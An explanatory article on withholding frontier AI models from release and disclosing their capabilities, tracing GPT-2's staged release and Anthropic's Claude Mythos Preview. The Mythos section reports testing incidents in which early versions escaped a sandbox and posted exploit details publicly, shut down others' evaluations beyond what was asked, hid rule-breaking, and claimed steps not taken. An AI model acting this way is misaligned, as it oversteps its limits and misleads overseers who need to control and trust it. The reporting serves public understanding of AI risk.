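# Withholding frontier AI models from general release, and disclosing what they can do

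## What developers decide when an unreleased model proves dangerous

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them and sell access to them. Companies test new models before releasing them, and sometimes find a dangerous capability. This is an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if the model acted wrongly. The best-known model found to have one is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026. A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to decide who may use the model and whom to tell about the finding.

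A model is generally available when anyone who signs up or pays can use it, subject only to ordinary terms of use. Under restricted access, only organisations or people the developer has selected or vetted can use it. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems. It usually begins before any outsider has access, and can continue even if no outsider ever gets it.

### From training to release

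A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them, first on text and other data and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Developers don't program in individual abilities and have to test the model to learn what it can do, so they may discover a dangerous capability at almost any point.

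OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path to release into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model trains and works during research in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring at this stage because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI described this step as a major change in risk. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before internal deployment and again before release to outsiders.

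Before staff use a model, OpenAI checks whether it gets around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves in them. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Ordinary research can also reveal a capability, because researchers sometimes run a model on a scale that no customer would. OpenAI gives the example of setting 10,000 agents (copies of a model working through multi-step tasks) to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A test of a single copy could easily miss what a group of that size can do.

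Tests that find nothing are weaker evidence than tests that find something. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompting and better surrounding software may draw out more later. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. In a 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

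OpenAI now argues that developers should make the first formal decision earlier, before much of the training has happened. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

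### Misuse and misbehaviour

People can misuse a model. A criminal, for example, might have it write an exploit, which is a working method for using a software flaw to break into or disrupt a system. A model can also misbehave by doing harm nobody asked for, such as getting around a restriction to finish a task and then hiding that it did so.

OpenAI's governance framework grades cyber offence and loss of control on separate scales. The top tier for cyber offence covers a model that, given suitable tools, can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, so not yet fixed) in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work, how well it can deceive and whether it can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so they are a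 less settled basis for a decision.

Keeping a model from the public mainly addresses misuse by outsiders, and only so long as nobody steals the weights. A misbehaving model can still do damage inside the company. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to apply mostly to systems in heavy use within the major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Staff can also misuse an internal model. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would work even against a malicious chief executive.

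The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, so declining to release the model is not enough.

### Three decisions

A developer whose unreleased model proves dangerous has to decide whether to release it, whether to disclose the dangerous capability, and whether to publish what the model produced with it, such as a list of flaws, a working exploit, a proof, or a new method. Public debate tends to focus on the first decision.

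A company can decide separately whether to release a model and what to disclose about it. It can announce what a model does without releasing it, or keep both the model and its capabilities secret. It can publish a theorem without ever releasing the system that proved it, or sell a model widely while withholding the exploits that the model wrote in testing. It can also tell a government or a group of affected companies first and the public months later.

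The harms also depend on what the developer releases. Someone with access to the model can use the ability repeatedly, against any target they choose. Once an exploit is public, people can use it without the model, but only against software that contains the flaw. Disclosing only that the capability exists doesn't give anyone the means to break into a system, but it shows rivals and attackers that the goal is within reach. It also gives defenders a reason to hurry, which they lack if the developer stays silent.

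Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided what a developer can release into the model itself, the material outsiders need to judge its risks (including test results), and the material they need to build a copy. A developer can withhold any of these separately. None of the categories covers a model's own discoveries, and whether to release those has become a pressing question as models have begun to find unknown flaws and prove new theorems.

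### The range of release options

Solaiman, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, also proposed the standard picture of release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed; staged release, in which the developer releases the system in steps; hosted access, usually through a web page; access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model; downloadable weights; and fully open, with training data and code included. The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study and audit the system, and the less control the developer has over it. At several of these levels, the developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to people it approves.

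For a model with a dangerous capability, the practical options come down to five.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and systems | Restrict it or shut it down; outsiders may not know that it exists |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Monitor use, end access |
| Vetted applicants | People or organisations that apply and pass a check | Monitor use, end access |
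| General availability with safeguards | Anyone who signs up or pays | Monitor use, tighten filters, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

The theory behind the middle rows comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, a developer lets people use a system's capabilities in controlled ways instead of handing over the system. Shevlane compared this with laboratories that print DNA sequences as a service, which can help research but could in theory help someone make a weapon. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. One example is the misuse classifier, a filter that screens requests and answers, then blocks or reroutes dangerous ones. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from altering the system, or building another version of it, to escape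 the use controls. Developers achieve much of this by keeping the weights on their own servers.

A developer can loosen some of these controls for users it has vetted. A security firm that tests its clients' defences, for example, may need answers that a misuse classifier blocks. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed to vet prospective partners on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was, which would compensate for the weaker filters.

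A developer can narrow or withdraw any form of access that leaves the weights in its own hands, but it cannot recall weights it has released. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). The safeguards inside the model do not hold for long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Sharing weights only with approved researchers gives limited protection, because they can pass the files on. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

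Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Closing an account does not recover the exploits its owner has already obtained. Users can share their logins, and a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation. A developer has good reason to start with narrow access when the danger is uncertain, because it can widen access later but can never fully undo that. The drawbacks are that outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about a closed model, and that a few rich companies choose who benefits from it. Solaiman gives the companies' control over who benefits as one of the main arguments for openness.

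### Who signs off a release

Developers set out how they will make these choices in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The basic rule is that if a model reaches a given threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further.

The companies make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company may deploy the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint board members. If the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment. According to OpenAI's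 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's rules may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a new version of the framework.

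Outsiders can seldom predict from a company's safety framework what the company will do with a dangerous model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers often could not tell who had the final say or a veto, and they found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development. The scores measure written commitments against a demanding standard, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

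### Publishing the finding

Developers usually report dangerous capabilities in a system card, which describes a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. System cards normally accompany a release, so a model kept inside the company may never have one. Anthropic's policy fills part of this gap by committing the company to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, the policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days.

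That duty applies only to risks from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and from automated research. The policy also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but has no separate threshold for hacking. Under the text in force since July 2026, an internal model whose only new danger was its skill at breaking into computers would not by itself require such an analysis. Anthropic may also redact a report to protect public safety, though it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Since 2024, California and the European Union have added legal duties to these voluntary ones.

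### Why a capability cannot be patched

Software security has an established custom for handling the flaws a model finds, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture can crash a photo viewer, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. The researcher reports this privately to the program's maintainers and gives them a deadline, often 90 days, to release an update that fixes it. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a slow maintainer could leave users exposed indefinitely. Even a prompt fix carries some risk, since attackers can compare the new version with the old, work out the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

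A developer can handle each flaw its model finds in this way, but not the model's ability to find flaws. The crash is in one program, and the maintainer's update removes it. The model can apply its skill to any program it can examine, so it can move on to another once the photo viewer is fixed. The skill is also dual-use, so deleting it would take it away from defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that AI can help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the same capabilities can help criminals exploit them. Misuse classifiers and refusal training make the skill harder to reach but leave it in the model. They also do nothing about a competitor whose next model has the same skill.

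Disclosing a capability therefore has no natural end point like the release of a fix. Secrecy is useful only until attackers obtain something comparable, whether from a rival's product, an open-weight model or a theft, and the developer withholding the model neither controls nor knows when that will happen. Defenders who have the capability before then get a head start. They can use that time to repair software before the attacks come, but they still have to fix one flaw at a time.

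## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in prose that often seemed human. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical ones. It also sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

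OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It had little evidence for this at the time. It had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of text) to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, but the announcement described no trial of phishing or impersonation.

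OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model from the paper, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

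### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI settled on a staged release. It would release larger and larger versions of GPT-2, and look at how people used each one before publishing the next.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
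| 20 August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, a technical report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts (117, 345 and 762 million) for the three smaller models.

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. It also considered how much human help the model needed to produce coherent text, whether anyone was already misusing it, and the demand for legitimate uses. At the same time, it gave partners in AI and security restricted access to the two larger versions.

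When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August, it said it intended to release the last version too, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change that plan.

### What OpenAI and its partners tested

Four research organisations studied the 774-million-parameter and full-size models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, as a disinformation team might, so unselected output would probably have seemed less credible.

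A Cornell survey later compared the sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said that the small gain over the 774-million version made the company more inclined to release the full one. This was a sensible way to judge the last step, but it measured the added risk against a model OpenAI had released only eleven weeks earlier. Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a large total increase in risk over several releases. The survey also didn't measure how much text a model could produce, although OpenAI had originally worried about deception at scale.

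The Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could generate propaganda for each. This was the most direct evidence of possible misuse, but it showed only that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, which they could already write themselves. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made its text harder to detect.

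Text generated by GPT-2 was difficult to detect reliably. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be usable, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, it would flag 95 of those and 495 posts by people, so most of the posts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed to be supplemented with human judgement and metadata, such as information about the account posting the text. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it.

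OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions already released. By November it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but accepted that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to monitor downloaded copies.

### The copies

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of copying the model. Jeremy Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Eighty rented processors could therefore train GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 including trial and error. A patient group could instead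 buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000, and wait ten months. Howard expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of GPT-2 in June. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of personal spending. Google supplied most of the computing free through a research programme, including hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

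The copy performed poorly. With OpenAI's help, Leahy measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on standard tests. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy attributed the gap to differences in the training setup and judged the copy less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. Withholding the code and settings therefore had some effect, because equal hardware and a published paper were not enough to reproduce GPT-2.

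On 20 August OpenAI wrote that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University released one before the end of the month. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the students, who had never worked on language models before, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Many of Grover's training settings worked with little change. The students rebuilt the training data by following OpenAI's published recipe, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The computing was worth about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate, and Google again provided it. The copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

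The students argued that delay only worked if copying the model was hard, and that they had shown it was not. They also wanted defenders to have the model, since the Grover researchers had found that such models were good at recognising machine-written text. By November other developers had released larger models, so preventing access was no longer a plausible reason to wait. OpenAI said it was completing its plan anyway, to give the field a "test case" of a full staged release.

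### Hype, openness and rehearsal

Many academic researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. According to Howard, they complained that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model and did not deserve the press coverage, and that OpenAI had withheld it to make it seem special. At the time, researchers normally published their trained models so that others could check and build on them. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, called the decision the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source".

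Some opponents thought that wide release would protect people. Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* quotes a magazine piece arguing that Photoshop had done society little harm because everyone knew about it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

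Howard argued that the most serious abuser was likely to be a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and that $100,000 would not stop it. The delay would mostly exclude small organisations, including those that might build defences. But Howard also disliked the idea of releasing a new threat without warning, and remained undecided.

The best defence of OpenAI was that if developers would one day build a dangerous model, they needed to practise holding models back while mistakes did little harm. This applied even if GPT-2 itself was safe. Leahy came round to this view within about a week of announcing the copy. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not persuaded him, but he changed his mind after another with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion on the forum LessWrong,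 quotes Leahy's new position that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when these "ultimately turn out to be wrong", because otherwise competition would erode every precaution. A commenter there pointed out that Leahy gave up little by withholding a model that barely worked.

### How the arguments held up

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and went on to co-found Anthropic, reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI had not foreseen the most disruptive use, which was producing low-grade web content for money. It had imagined an adversary as skilled as itself, but abuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use.

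The critics were therefore largely right about the danger of GPT-2 itself. For eleven weeks anyone could download a version whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's, and OpenAI found no misuse. The period was short and OpenAI had a limited view of how people used the model, but the evidence gives little reason to think that withholding the full version prevented much harm. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI also wanted the publicity.

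The effects on open research were mixed. Outsiders had the full weights within nine months, and the students' replacement for the training data became a standard resource. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month. But OpenAI became less open. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it offered access through an API and did not release the weights.

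Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 produced more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This can't be tested, and some developers would have built larger models anyway. The chip company Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019. Clark also estimated that training GPT-2, which cost perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019, would cost $250 to $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. This is a strong argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, provided that somebody uses the time well.

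The episode had some success as a rehearsal. Hugging Face and the Grover team adopted similar staged releases, and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and researchers, began a project on publication norms. But Solaiman found in 2023 that there was still no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

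Parts of the episode recurred when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been another author of the GPT-2 announcement. Some people again suspected hype. That month a Hacker News user reposted a 2019 news story about GPT-2 being too dangerous to release, and a commenter listed that warning among years of exaggerated claims by AI companies. Anthropic, like OpenAI before it, chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed giving that choice to a neutral board, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

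In 2019 OpenAI conjectured that people would misuse GPT-2's fluent text, while in 2026 Anthropic had already watched Mythos Preview find and exploit real software flaws. GPT-2's partners could measure how readers responded to its text but could not make readers less vulnerable to it, so their preparation had no obvious end point. Those who received Mythos Preview early could use their head start to repair their own software.

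## Claude Mythos Preview: what testing found and why it was withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic had not trained it specifically to break into computers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, team members Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the model's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so Anthropic had reason to expect similar skill in their models soon.

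### From training to the announcement

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early results in training suggested that it would be unusually capable. With previous models, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. This time, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, to guard against damage to the company's internal systems.

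During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of coding tools that let it act on its own. Researchers ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence that it was pursuing goals of its own, though it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and internal use began on 24 February.

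The one-day review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit, unprompted, on several obscure but public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. The review had not tested the model enough in long working sessions, where these incidents arose, and such rare behaviour shows up only in a very large number of records.

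Testing in this period also showed how good the model was at hacking, and Anthropic decided to offer it to a small number of partners for defensive work. By the announcement, many of them had been using it for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The public learned of the model about two weeks before its launch, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post through a misconfigured content management system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, quotes the draft as calling the model "a step change" and warning that models would soon exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. For those two weeks, rivals and attackers could know that the capability existed, but nobody outside the company and its partners had the test results.

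On 7 April, after briefing US officials, Anthropic published the announcement, the red team's technical account, the system card and a separate assessment of alignment risk. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. It said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing safeguards for the model's successors.

### What the tests measured

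Standard hacking exercises had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public benchmark, and Mythos Preview solved every one on all ten attempts. The company therefore relied more on tests with real software, and compared the results with those of Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model.

| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
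| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits |
| Open-source programs | Cause the most severe crash possible from about 7,000 starting points | One crash at level 3 of 5, none higher | Full control (level 5) of 10 programs |

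CyberGym provides the weakest support for withholding the model. A model passes a task by making a program crash, which is well short of breaking into a computer. The flaws are also already public, so some may be in a model's training data. Mythos Preview's lead over the older model later shrank from 16 percentage points to 9, because the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 raised the older model's score to 74%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the higher figure in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It also suspects that Mythos Preview's score was close to the highest achievable, because some task descriptions are too vague.

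The Firefox test showed a much larger difference. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had since fixed them. Anthropic gave each model examples of the crashes those flaws caused, sorted into 50 groups, and asked it to build an exploit that could run code of its choosing. In the full test's 250 trials, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. Almost every success used the same two flaws, but the model still outperformed its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough on their own to take over a user's computer.

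The programs in the open-source test were up to date, so a model that took complete control of one had both found and exploited a flaw nobody had fixed. Each model ran once from each starting point. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, compared with about 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. The largest difference was again in exploitation, where Opus 4.6 had almost no success.

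### Flaws in real software

The red team also used Mythos Preview to search for zero-days in widely used software. Once asked to look for flaws in a program, the model nearly always worked without further help. Anthropic highlighted three of the flaws it found, which the software's maintainers had fixed by then.

The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and it found several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

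The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The researchers did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The discovery is good evidence that the model can read code closely, but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

More alarmingly, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an attacker with no account complete control of some servers. It found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

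Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of other serious flaws. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic used these figures to estimate that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. The estimate is uncertain because the company sent the reports that looked most severe for checking first, and the rest may be less reliable.

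More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe them without helping attackers. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the text. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash proves that a document existed in April but not that the flaw in it is serious, so at the time readers had to take most of the findings on trust.

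### Why the safety framework did not decide the matter

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, would have allowed general release.

Anthropic had adopted version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it tested models mainly to see whether they had crossed a threshold. Version 3 kept capability thresholds but no longer called them AI Safety Levels, and required a fuller judgement of overall risk. When a new model is much more capable, its system card now explains how the model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report.

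Mythos Preview was the first model to go through this process. It had reached the top of the scale on many objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on the opinions of staff who used the model. The company concluded that all the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low.

Anthropic thought the model could save even experts substantial time in work on known chemical and biological weapons. It judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" with misuse classifiers for these subjects in place.

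On the risk of new chemical and biological weapons, experts found the model good at combining published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a trial, no biology PhD using it produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic believed this risk would stay low even if the model were generally available, though with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an AI system that compresses two years of progress into one. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power. One of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous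 model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model behaved better on average than any earlier Claude model, but it was more capable and staff supervised it less, so its rare failures could do more harm. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them dangerous for this model but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable ones.

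None of these conclusions ruled out general release, and the policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic therefore made its own judgement about what would happen if anyone could use the model. The world's software contained many unfixed flaws, and the model could turn such flaws into attacks, even for people who lacked the skill themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it to find a way into a program overnight and woken to a complete, working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in May that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally.

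Anthropic also lacked filters that it trusted to stop such uses. It monitored its partners' requests with classifiers but did not block any on that basis, to avoid hindering their defensive work. In generally available models with strong hacking skills, it planned to block requests for things like computer worms and, in most cases, exploits. Anthropic said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and eventually wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview at scale. It intended the restriction to be temporary from the start. The policy had not required the restriction, so the company could lift it without breaking the policy. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

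### What outside evaluators found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported results on two kinds of task in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

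The institute's simulated attacks were harder. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

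The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

A month after the launch, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to Epoch AI, partners had received this version on 7 April, while some evaluators had tested an earlier one. The first published results therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic was withholding.

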